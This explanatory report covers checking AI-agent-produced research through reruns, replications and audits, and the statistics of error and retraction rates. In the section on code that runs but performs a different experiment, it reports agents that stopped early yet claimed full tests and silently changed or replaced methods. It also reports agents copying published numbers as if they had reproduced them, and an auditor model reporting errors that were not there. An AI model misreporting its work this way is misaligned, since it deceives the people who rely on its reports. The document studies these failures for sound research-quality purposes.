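Researchers who plant a fault also choose its size, which can affect how often it is found. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model tested 24 deliberately flawed medical prediction programs by sending them questions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one program, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a medical condition, the smallest effect they reversed. The model's sensitivity would probably have been lower if more of the flaws had been small. A fixed script found all 24 flaws, but its design made this almost certain.

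Some planted errors are too strange to be a useful guide to real ones. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, inserted spelling errors, reversed meanings and absurd phrases into academic papers. When Gemini 3.0 Pro received many papers at once, it reported absurdities that were not there, including a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues recommend smaller batches and a program that checks whether each reported error appears in the text. This would catch an invented quotation but not a mistaken objection to a real quotation.

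In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted subtler faults in the designs of published machine-learning experiments. A language model changed one choice in each design, for example by giving one method more tuning than its competitor. The typical change affected only 2% of the text. Other models then saw each pair of designs in both orders and had to pick the sounder one. They received credit only if they picked the original both times, so guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific or looked more conventional.

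These careful edits did not always create a real fault. Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a human-reviewed sample that 86% of the pairs are valid. They also removed pairs that a group of models had found easy, so the 77.9% probably understates how well Opus 5 would do on an unselected set. But comparing two versions is easier than the job of a journal's auditor, which has only one.

The alternative to planting faults is to have people read everything, including the records that the auditor passed. *ReproBridge* (2026) did this for 818 outcomes of attempts to reproduce results from eight machine-learning papers. Two people found 39 invalid outcomes. OpenAI's Codex had flagged 31 of them (79.5%) and Claude 24 (61.5%), and each wrongly flagged only four of the 779 valid outcomes. So natural faults are not always hard to detect, at least when an auditor can see how the code ran. But reading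 818 outcomes turned up only 39 faults, so these detection rates are imprecise. Even if the outcomes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Codex's rate would run from about 64% to 89%.

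## Re-running the work and repeating the experiment

An auditor that only reads a record has to infer what the code would do. A checker with the files and enough time can run the code, rewrite it from the paper's description, or collect new data and test the claim again. Each of these checks relies on less of the agent's own work than the one before:

| Check | What the checker reuses | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
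|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Code and data | Missing files or packages, and reported numbers that the code does not produce | A method that differs from the paper's, typed-in results, flawed data |
| Reproduction | Data | Bugs in the agent's script, and steps that the paper leaves out | Mislabeled or contaminated data |
| Replication | The claim and the design | Flaws in the original data, and results due to chance | A flaw in the design that the second team copies |

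The leaf study could have the last kind of fault, because the agent had several photographs of each leaf and divided them at random. The second team can detect this with new leaves only if it keeps all photographs of a leaf in the same set. If it also divides them at random, its score will be inflated too.

Simply re-running the work can reveal flaws that reviewers miss when they read only the text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 studies that AI agents produced over twelve weeks. In the final week, one of the laboratories involved started a journal for such studies. Running the code and data revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text, though the article gives no count.

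### Deciding whether two results agree

A checker who reruns the leaf study and gets 0.86 instead of 0.87 needs a rule for what counts as agreement. With the same code, data, software and seed, each run should give the same accuracy as before, apart from tiny differences from processors adding numbers in a different order. A larger difference suggests that a file, a setting or a library has changed.

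With new seeds, some variation is normal. Suppose the checker trains both programs again with five new seeds:

| Runs | Accuracy for each seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, new method | 0.86, 0.85, 0.87, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Rerun, new method | 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.86, 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Rerun, ordinary method | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.84 |

The new method's mean fell by 0.01. To judge whether chance could explain this, the checker compares the drop with the spread between seeds:

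1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.016 in the paper's runs and 0.019 in the rerun.
2. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(0.016²/5 + 0.019²/5), or about 0.011.
3. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 standard errors in each direction, or 0.025.
4. The interval for the difference is 0.01 ± 0.025, or −0.015 to 0.035.

The interval includes zero, so the rerun gives no good reason to doubt the 0.87. But it also includes 0.03, the whole improvement the paper claims over the ordinary method, so five seeds are too few to confirm the number. With twenty seeds on each side and the same spread, the interval's margin would shrink from 0.025 to about 0.011.

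A checker who wants to claim agreement should therefore decide before the rerun on the largest difference that would be unimportant, and require the whole interval to fall within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, the results from the five seeds are inconclusive.

The paper's main claim is that the new method improves on the ordinary one, which the checker can test by comparing the two seed by seed. In the rerun, the new method scored higher by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.03, an average of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.032. The new method still beats the ordinary one, and the reported improvement of 0.03 is within the interval. The rerun would have failed under a rule that required results to match to two decimals. These intervals cover only the variation between seeds, so they don't account for mislabeled photographs, which would affect every run.

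The success rate of a set of replications can depend heavily on the method used to judge success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a large set of replications whose estimated success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen methods. Anyone who picks the method after seeing the results can therefore make the same evidence look reassuring or alarming.

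### Running agent-written code on another machine

The code has to run before anyone can compare results. A checker should run it in a clean environment, with only the operating system's standard packages and whatever the agent declared, because the agent's own machine may contain undeclared software.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 programming tasks to the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Every prompt asked for complete code and a full list of required packages. The researchers reset a machine before each test, installed only the listed packages and ran the project. They counted any project that needed a fix as a failure.

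Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 60% | 80% | 73% |
| Gemini | 100% | 71% | 28% | 72% |
| Codex | 88% | 54% | 24% | 60% |
| All three | 89% | 62% | 44% | 68% |

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Fifty came from bugs in the code, such as wrong file paths and variables without a starting value, and another 16 projects were too malformed to process. The failures also include 14 projects that ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. On average, a person spent 15 minutes debugging each failed project, which means many failures of this kind take little time to investigate.

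A project that runs today may behave differently later. One machine-learning project listed three packages but loaded 52, because packages depend on other packages. The installer fetches most of these automatically, and unless the record fixes their versions, someone who installs the project next year may get different ones. Vangala and colleagues recommend publishing the exact version of every package. Their average ratios of loaded to declared packages are less useful than this example, because the text and a chart disagree. For Java, the ratio is 18.4 in the text and 9.5 in the chart.

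The 68.3% figure is not an estimate for scientific records, because the tasks included web servers and business software as well as data analysis, the agents date from 2025, and Vangala and colleagues counted a project as successful if it ran, whether or not its output was right. Research code also depends on datasets and trained models, and a list of packages does not help when these are missing, as they were for most of the repositories that Shen and colleagues had to set aside.

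### Agents that re-run published studies

Re-running the work takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tested whether agents can do it. Most of these tests use published work by human researchers, where the expected results are known.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) is the only randomized trial among them. It assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had ChatGPT do the work with minimal supervision. Each team received a social-science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few preselected results, look for coding errors and propose up to two further tests of the findings.

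The teams without AI reproduced the results in 94% of cases, the AI-assisted teams in 91% and the AI-led teams in 37%. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, and the teams without it found significantly more major coding errors. This may be because people relied too much on the assistant, a problem that earlier research on human-AI teams has documented. For a journal, the missed errors may matter more than the reproduction rates, because faulty code can still reproduce the published number exactly.

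The 37% figure is weak evidence about current agents. Brodeur and colleagues ran the trial between February and November 2024, with a chat assistant instead of an agent that works directly in the files, and they describe the figure as a lower bound. They also say that checking a study usually costs hundreds of dollars, so even an unreliable automated check could be useful where nobody would pay for a human one.

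Newer agents do much better at a similar task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex on 54 papers. The researchers gave the agents the papers' data and code, with titles and authors' names removed, and asked for 221 specific results, such as the value of a coefficient. Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%.

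Much of the gap came from broken setups. The original code often referred to folders on its author's computer or needed packages that it did not list. Claude Code fixed all of these problems, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that were identical in all three of their manual runs. The rates therefore measure how well agents re-run working code, not how much social science is reproducible.

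The ten impossible tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents recognized all ten when they had only the files. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the published number. In another test, the agents had the paper and were told to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% and Codex's was 60%.

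Across all 221 tasks, however, both changes slightly improved Claude Code's accuracy and clearly improved Codex's. An average score can therefore hide a checker's most serious failure, reporting a successful reproduction that never took place. Ten tasks are too few to measure how often this happens, but withholding the published numbers until the agent has submitted its own is an easy precaution.

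Older benchmark scores no longer indicate how well agents can reproduce published work. When CORE-Bench, which tests agents on published code and data, appeared in 2024, the best agent scored 19% on its hardest level. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on its 28 social-science papers, and both answered every question correctly. With titles and names removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%, so the agents may have answered some questions by recognizing the papers. PaperBench is harder because agents have to replicate the results of machine-learning papers without the original code. Its best agent initially scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts, but that result also predates the current agents.

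### Rewriting the analysis from the paper

An agent that writes its own code can't inherit a bug from the original script, but it has to work out every step from the description. In Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues' *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a language model first extracts the methods from a paper and makes copies of its tables with the numbers removed. A separate agent receives only the methods, the empty tables and the data, and writes new code to fill in the tables. A program then compares each cell with the original.

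Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of language models and agent software on 48 economics and political-science papers that people had already verified as reproducible. They looked mainly at regression coefficients, which estimate how an outcome changes with another variable. Depending on the combination, 78–91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, compared with the 68% that would have matched by guessing that every coefficient was positive.

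These percentages exclude coefficients the agents failed to produce. The best combination, GPT-5.4 running in software called OpenCode, produced 81% of the coefficients and got the sign right for 91% of those, or about 74% of the total. It came within 2% of the original value for 43% of the coefficients it produced.

More than 80% of its coefficients also fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. This test is easy to pass when the original estimate is imprecise. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, any value from 0.004 to 0.396 passes, even though 0.004 would mean almost no effect.

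Reproducing a paper cost between $0.93 and $7.54 where the software reported a cost. The average run took 8 to 35 minutes, depending on the combination, and the best combination was the slowest and most expensive. A journal could afford several attempts at these prices, and would need them because results vary between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers, the overall grade of most tables barely changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by a statistically significant amount.

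A language model traced the discrepancies and attributed the largest group of errors to gaps or mistakes in the papers' descriptions. One paper did not give the code that identified Democrats in its data. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. A reproduction can therefore fail because the paper's description is poor, even when the original result is right.

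Sometimes a paper describes a necessary step, but the agent doesn't see why it matters. The Russian-language article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an astronomical distance scale of about 2.70 kiloparsecs. The researchers chose twelve versions of the analysis in advance, and the results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. The only version that matched depended on a small correction to the stars' measured positions. The original paper stated this correction, but the agents did not recognize its importance until they saw its effect. If an agent had tried versions until one gave 2.70, its report would have looked like a successful reproduction.

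*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter numerical standard to a broader set of studies. For each of 180 studies, Claude Opus 4.7 received a claim, the paper and the data, and wrote its own analysis five times. The researchers averaged the five results and compared the average with the original result, both expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

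The model produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. Of its estimates for the other 169, 24% were within 0.05 of the original effect, 50% were within 0.20, and 80% led to the same conclusion. Holtdirk and colleagues lacked the original data for some studies and used data from later replications instead. The model succeeded less often on those studies, as one would expect with data from different people.

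Human analysts also get different numbers from the same data. For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with people who had reanalyzed the same claims:

| Agreement with the original | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The model's higher agreement does not make it the better analyst, because the human analysts could choose any defensible method, while the model had to test the claim as the paper stated it. The model's results correlated moderately with the original effects (0.46) but hardly at all with the human analysts' results (0.11).

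When several methods are defensible, a single published number is a poor target for a repeat analysis to match. In an earlier project, 73 human teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports twenty independent runs of Claude Code and Codex on that question. Codex's methods varied as much as the human teams' and Claude Code's varied more, but the agents' range of effects and their conclusions were broadly similar to those of the human teams. A checker could compare a new result with such a range, though producing the range requires many analyses.

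The success rates of these studies look contradictory until one compares the tasks:

| Study | What the agent had | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Paper, data and code | The team reproduced the selected results | 37% (AI-led) |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Data and code | Correct value or answer | 62.1% and 93.4% |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and methods description | Same sign | 78–91% |
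| Holtdirk and colleagues | Paper, data and claim | Effect within 0.05 | 24% |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Paper, data and claim | Same conclusion | 80% |

The two years between the tools probably explain much of the difference between 37% and 93.4%. Alizadeh and colleagues also selected results that were certain to reproduce, and Kohler and colleagues selected papers that people had verified. The 24% and 80% figures describe the same analyses, so neither the agent nor the studies can explain the gap between them. A platform that advertises an "80% reproduction rate" should therefore state what the agent received and how close its results had to be to the originals.

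### Code that runs but performs a different experiment

A rerun can finish without errors and return plausible numbers even when the agent has changed the experiment. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes with ABE-Ralph, a system that reproduces machine-learning papers under a fixed protocol.

Before coding starts, ABE-Ralph saves the protocol in a structured file that lists the dataset, training settings, baselines, metrics and required parts of the method. The file limits what an agent may do when something goes wrong. If the program runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink the images.

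ABE-Ralph then makes three checks. First, it checks that the method beats or loses to the baseline as it did in the paper, and that its score is within a set tolerance of the published one. Second, it checks the code and logs for changes to the experiment's logic. Third, it searches the code's structure for the required parts of the method.

Of 30 runs, 93% executed successfully, but only 13 passed all three checks. The other 17 had one or more of these problems:

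| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early but claimed a full test | 16 | It tested one of three required configurations |
| The agent changed the setup without saying so | 6 | A download failed, so it trained a model from scratch instead of starting from a trained one |
| The agent replaced the method | 5 | It used a text search in place of a text generator that would not run |
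| The experiment was too small for the claimed advantage to appear | 4 | A simple model beat the one that the paper had found to be better |
| The agent saved a correct value under the wrong name | 2 | An automatic check rejected correct scores |

These problems differ in seriousness. A wrong name in a results file is easy to correct, but if the agent replaced the method, it never tested the claim. Too small an experiment could lead a checker to reject a sound paper. If someone reran the leaf study with a tenth of the photographs and the new method did worse, the result might show only that the method needs more data.

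Yu and colleagues attribute most of the unfinished experiments to limits on memory and computing time. That is understandable, but a report that omits the unfinished experiments is still misleading. The agent could say that it tested one of three configurations, and readers could then decide how much weight to give the partial result.

Comparing the final numbers did little to prevent these problems. When Yu and colleagues removed the numerical check, ABE-Ralph's average score fell by 0.7 points, compared with 5.5 points when they removed the check of the experiment's logic. Thirty runs are a small sample, and the count of 17 depends on ABE-Ralph's own checks, which could wrongly reject a sound run. But the examples still show that code can run without repeating the experiment, so a reproduction report should give evidence for each.

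### New data and new physical experiments

Suppose all the diseased leaves in the leaf study came from one greenhouse with yellowish lighting. A program could reach 0.87 by recognizing the light, and neither new code nor new photographs from the same greenhouse would change that. The second team would need plants from other places and its own camera.

Agents can replicate some studies without a laboratory by testing a published claim on data from another source. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) evaluates this ability on 19 social-science papers for which human experts have written replication reports. It also examines how the agent does the replication, because an agent that hasn't tested a claim properly could still guess correctly that it won't replicate.

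A replication needs enough data to detect the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 0.84 to 0.87, the plant researcher would need about 2,200 photographs for each method, each of a different leaf. Testing both methods on the same photographs would reduce this number by an amount that depends on how often the methods make the same mistakes.

The true improvement may also be smaller than the reported one, especially if the agent tried forty versions and published the best. Stewart-Williams notes in *Should We Trust Social Science Research?* that, in the replications judged by thirteen methods, even the findings that held up had effects roughly half as large as in the original studies. Some decline is normal when researchers repeat only positive results, since those are more likely to have benefited from chance. If the leaf study's real improvement were 0.015 instead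 of 0.03, the researcher would need about 9,000 photographs for each method.

Repeating a physical experiment takes time and resources that faster computers do not save. Another laboratory needs the materials, the instruments and people who know the technique, and an experiment on plants still has to wait for them to grow. The second team also gives up time it could have spent on its own research. A funder can reasonably reserve this check for claims it is about to act on, after simpler checks have removed the records with broken code or untraceable numbers.

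Controls with known outcomes make a failed replication easier to interpret. If the program can't recognize disease on leaves with obvious symptoms and a laboratory-confirmed infection, the problem may be the new camera or a mistake in the setup. If it recognizes disease on those leaves reliably but the new training method brings no improvement, the result counts against the paper's claim.

Repeating an experiment does not test every part of a claim. A second laboratory could have followed the recipe for the "novel" materials that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues discuss and confirmed that it produced the same compounds. Checking whether the compounds were new required comparing them with materials that other scientists had already described.

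## What error and retraction rates say about trust

Few claims will ever get a replication, and a platform that receives thousands of papers cannot rerun them all. It has to judge most records by how often similar ones turn out to be faulty. Published rates range from about 0.02% to 84%, largely because they count four different things:

| Rate | What it counts | How the leaf paper could add to it |
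|---|---|---|
| Retraction | Papers that a journal has formally withdrawn | A reader complains, and the journal investigates and withdraws the paper |
| Detectable error | Papers with a fault that a particular check can find | A program finds that the paper cites an article that does not exist |
| Failed replication | Findings that did not hold up with new data | New leaves show no improvement |
| Failed integrity audit | Records that break at least one rule on an auditor's list | The paper reports five seeds and the logs show four |

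The leaf paper could fail an audit because of a missing random seed even if the new training method works. Passing the audit wouldn't guarantee that the result replicates, and the journal might never retract the paper if it didn't.

The 84% is the integrity failure rate in Lee and colleagues' benchmark of agent-written papers. Most figures for the other three rates come from papers written by people.

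### Why retractions undercount faults

Journals retracted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, but the share of retracted articles has stayed below 0.22% every year. These figures come from the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, as reported in UA.News' *National Academies call for faster corrections or retractions of scientific papers*. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) notes that other estimates, which use different databases and periods, range from 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers.

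A paper is retracted only after someone notices the fault and reports it, an editor investigates, and the journal decides that a correction would not be enough. Faulty papers escape retraction at every step. Retractions also come almost 2.4 years after publication on average, so recent papers have had little time to go through the process.

This delay distorts the rate further when the literature is growing fast. If the number of agent-written papers doubled every year, this year's retractions would mostly be of papers from 2.4 years ago, when there were about a fifth as many. Dividing this year's retractions by this year's papers would then give only about a fifth of the share that journals eventually retract.

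Retraction rates also depend on how hard publishers look for faults. Jonas Oppenlaender of the University of Oulu compared rates at the Association for Computing Machinery and the nine publishers with the most retractions, according to a report that Library Learning Space reposted. He calculated 3.97 retractions per 10,000 articles for Elsevier and 6.21 for Wiley, and found that rates across all ten publishers differ by two orders of magnitude. He attributes the differences to editorial culture and detection methods as well as misconduct.

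A single publisher's cleanup can change the worldwide number of retractions. Wiley retracted 11,000 papers after it acquired the publisher Hindawi, which caused a spike around 2023 in the figures that Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, presented to a US congressional subcommittee. Those papers could make up about a sixth of the site's database, which holds over 68,000 retractions according to its *Weekend reads*. Retraction Watch told the subcommittee that a growing retraction rate is a sign of progress, but that retractions still take too long and happen too rarely.

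Publishers differ in how many suspect papers they retract, even when those papers are publicly listed. IRIT, a computer-science institute in Toulouse, lists papers with "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. These phrases often come from software that rewords copied text. According to IRIT's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, Hindawi has retracted 759 of its 857 listed papers (89%) and Frontiers 72 of 133 (54%). Frontiers ranks eighth of 68 publishers, so the 60 below it have recorded rates of at most 54%, although some of those rates are too low because the publishers did not update their records.

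*Retraction data are still useless* (2026) argues that retractions are too rare to represent the literature. It contrasts a retraction rate of around 0.2% with estimates that 40% to over 80% of the remaining papers are unreliable. Estimates that high probably count failed replications as unreliable work, a much stricter standard than editors apply. But even if only 5% of papers were unreliable, using the retraction rate as the base rate would underestimate that share by a factor of 25.

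### Invented references in biomedical papers

Detectable faults rarely lead to retraction, as Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University showed in an audit published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They searched 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 for references to articles that do not exist.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program checked the 97.1 million references, each of which carried an identifier for an article in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. The program compared the article named in the reference with the one the identifier belonged to. If they did not match, and further filters did not explain the difference, it searched PubMed and three other databases. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated.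 If the article existed under another identifier, the program recorded an ordinary reference error.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 880 overall. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from early 2026 it was one in 277, about ten times the 2023 level, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The more widely reported twelvefold increase refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51 at the end of 2025.

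Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. They had retracted or corrected the other 1.6%, about 45 papers, but Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that none of the retractions or corrections addressed fake references. Anyone relying on publishers' notices would therefore not have learned about any of the fake references.

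A paper with a fabricated reference may still report correct results. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, though one had 18 out of 30. The consequences are probably worse when a paper's conclusions depend on its references, as in the 79 systematic reviews on the list.

The audit also shows how accurate a check has to be when faults are rare. Topaz and colleagues put their program's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, at 91%. About 364 of the 4,046 flags would be false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references. A program that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of references would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, far more than the number of real fabrications the audit found.

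Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the program's validation measured precision but not recall (sensitivity), so nobody knows how many fabricated references it missed. If the program caught half of them, the real number would be about twice what it found. The audit also skipped references without PubMed identifiers and could not determine what caused the fabrications. Possible causes include paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and careless use of language models.

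### What large replication projects found

Replications fail far more often than journals retract papers. The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers tested claims from social-science papers that appeared between 2009 and 2018. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes its three main tests:

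| What the researchers did | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the original analysis on the original data | 143 | 74% of papers agreed at least approximately, and 54% precisely |
| Analyzed the original data in other reasonable ways | 100 | 74% of the analyses led to the same conclusion |
| Tested the claim with new data | 164 | 49% of papers replicated |

In the last row, a replication is successful if it was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 55.1% of the 274 individual claims replicated by that criterion. The figure for papers is lower because it weights papers equally, regardless of how many claims the researchers tested in each.

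Earlier projects found similar or lower rates. According to The New York Times (2026), one matched the original results for 39 of 100 psychology papers, and another confirmed fewer than half of 50 results in cancer biology. These rates describe published findings, most of which were positive, so they do not mean that half of all experiments are wrong.

The SCORE researchers found that their measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a platform probably cannot use one of these rates as a substitute for another. A paper whose analysis someone has repeated exactly may still be unlikely to replicate. People who tried to predict which claims would replicate were right 76% or 78% of the time, depending on the method. None of the three automated prediction systems was consistently effective.

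In the first test, reproduced results at least approximately matched the published ones for 91% of papers when the original researchers had shared data and code, but for only 38% when the SCORE researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. A low agreement rate can therefore reflect poor records as well as wrong results.

### What a passed check adds

A platform that has estimated its base rate of faulty records can calculate how much a passed check should increase its trust in a record. For illustration, if 500 of 1,000 records are faulty, a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would pass 100 of the faulty records and 450 of the sound ones. A record that passes would then have an 82% chance of being sound, up from 50% before the check.

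Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation for any base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*:

chance that a passed record is sound = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [(1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − s)]

The numerator is the share of records that are sound and pass. The denominator adds those that are faulty and pass. For three different base rates, the same check gives these results:

| Faulty records before the check | Sound records that pass, per 1,000 | Faulty records that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a passed record is sound | Chance that a flagged record is faulty |
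|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 10 | 99% | 30% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% | 89% |
| 84% | 144 | 168 | 46% | 98% |

When 84% of records are faulty, a record that passes the check is still more likely to be faulty than sound. If a platform rejected every flagged record when only 5% were faulty, most of the records it rejected would be sound.

Checks are easier to compare using odds, the number of sound records for every faulty one. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − f)/(1 − s), which is 4.5 for this check. Going from 16% sound to 95% sound requires multiplying the odds by about 100. A check with the same false-positive rate would need a sensitivity of about 99% to do that.

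Some real checks achieve much less. A pass from Luo and colleagues' auditor multiplied the odds that a project was sound by 3.2 when the auditor had access to the logs and code, but by only 1.06 when it had the papers alone. If half of the projects are faulty, a pass based on the paper alone raises the chance that a project is sound from 50% to 51%.

These calculations apply only to faults the check can detect. A platform can't multiply the odds by 4.5 again when a record passes a second check, because both checks may miss the same faults.

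### Estimating the base rate from an imperfect audit

The share of records that an audit flags is not the base rate, because the audit flags some sound records and misses some faulty ones. The flagged share *q* consists of both correct flags and false alarms:

q = b × s + (1 − b) × f

Solving for *b*, and writing specificity for 1 − f, gives:

b = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

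If the check described above flags 45% of records, the estimated base rate is (0.45 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%. Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The estimated base rate depends heavily on the check's error rates. With a specificity of 80% instead of 90%, the same 45% would imply a base rate of 42%. If a check is hardly better than guessing, the formula's denominator is close to zero, so a tiny mistake in the error rates can change the estimate drastically. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as a negative rate, which usually means the sample is too small or the assumed error rates are wrong.

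The 84% in Lee and colleagues' benchmark is also the share of submissions that the auditor flagged. Using it as a base rate, as in the table above, assumes that the auditor's mistakes cancel out. If the auditor caught every faulty submission but wrongly failed 42% of flawless ones, as in the earlier example of a 3% error rate per criterion, the corrected base rate would be about 72%. Nobody has measured the auditor's false-positive rate, so the true figure is uncertain.

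Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. For an audit of *n* records, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

√(q(1 − q)/n) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula treats the check's error rates as known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from a set of records whose condition is already clear, and that estimate has its own sampling error. For a corrected rate of 50%, the approximate 95% confidence intervals would be:

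| Records audited | Error rates known exactly | Error rates measured on 50 faulty and 50 sound records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36–64% | 33–67% |
| 1,000 | 46–54% | 39–61% |

Once a platform has audited 1,000 records, auditing more would barely narrow the second interval. The platform would learn more by testing the check on additional records whose faults are already known.

An audit gives a reliable estimate of the error rate only if the audited records represent the rest. A platform that audits only the papers readers complain about will probably overestimate the rate, while one that audits only papers with complete files will probably underestimate it. Choosing records at random avoids both problems and prevents submitters from predicting which papers will be audited.

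Random audits should also include records that passed the usual check, because otherwise the platform never finds out what the check misses. In the example with a 50% base rate, 550 of 1,000 records passed and 100 of those were faulty. If auditors thoroughly examined 55 of the passed records, chosen at random, they would find about ten faulty ones. The platform could then estimate that 18% of its passed records are faulty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10–30%.

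### Choosing the comparison group

The leaf study belongs to several groups: plant-disease papers, papers produced by the same model version, papers produced with the same workflow (the software and instructions around the model), and papers from the same researcher. Each group may have a different base rate.

For integrity faults, the agent that produced a record is probably more informative than the record's discipline. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the share of submissions that failed the integrity check ranged from 27% to 100% between agents working on the same problems. Success rates in the SCORE replications varied less across disciplines, from 42.5% to 63.1%, though *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* describes some of these estimates as very uncertain. This comparison is limited because replication and integrity are different measures. The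 agents also ran in different software, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the workflow.

A model's failure rate in a laboratory test is a poor base rate for published papers, which people have edited and selected. CIDRAP cites earlier estimates that 30–69% of the references that language models generate on biomedical topics are fabricated. The rate in published papers is far lower, partly because many authors do not get their references from a model and some check the references a model gives them.

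A narrow group fits the record better but contains fewer audits. If a researcher has had three random audits and all three records were sound, their true fault rate could still be as high as 63%. One compromise is to treat a larger group's rate as if it came from a small number of earlier audits. Suppose half of the records from one model version are faulty, and the platform counts this as ten audits with five faults. After three sound audits, the researcher's estimated rate is 5/13, or 38%. After twenty, it is 5/30, or 17%. The weight of ten audits is a choice, and it should be lower if researchers who use that model differ greatly.

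### How quickly the rates go out of date

New models can make a measured rate obsolete within months. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity criteria and the later Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%. A platform that judged the newer model's papers by the older model's rate would trust them too little.

Rates can also get worse, as the increase in fabricated references shows. Measures that take years to collect are especially unsuitable for agent-written work. The SCORE results came out in 2026 but describe papers from 2009 to 2018, and by the time a typical retraction appears, the model that wrote the paper may no longer be available.

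When a new model version appears, a platform could start with the previous version's rate, give it little weight and audit more of the new version's first submissions. It would also need accurate provenance records to know which version wrote each paper.

### Whether group rates are unfair

Careful submitters can reasonably object to having their papers judged by a group's error rate. If 84% of the papers from some workflow are faulty, a researcher who checked every number will see their paper treated as only 46% likely to be sound, even after it passes the check, because other people were careless.

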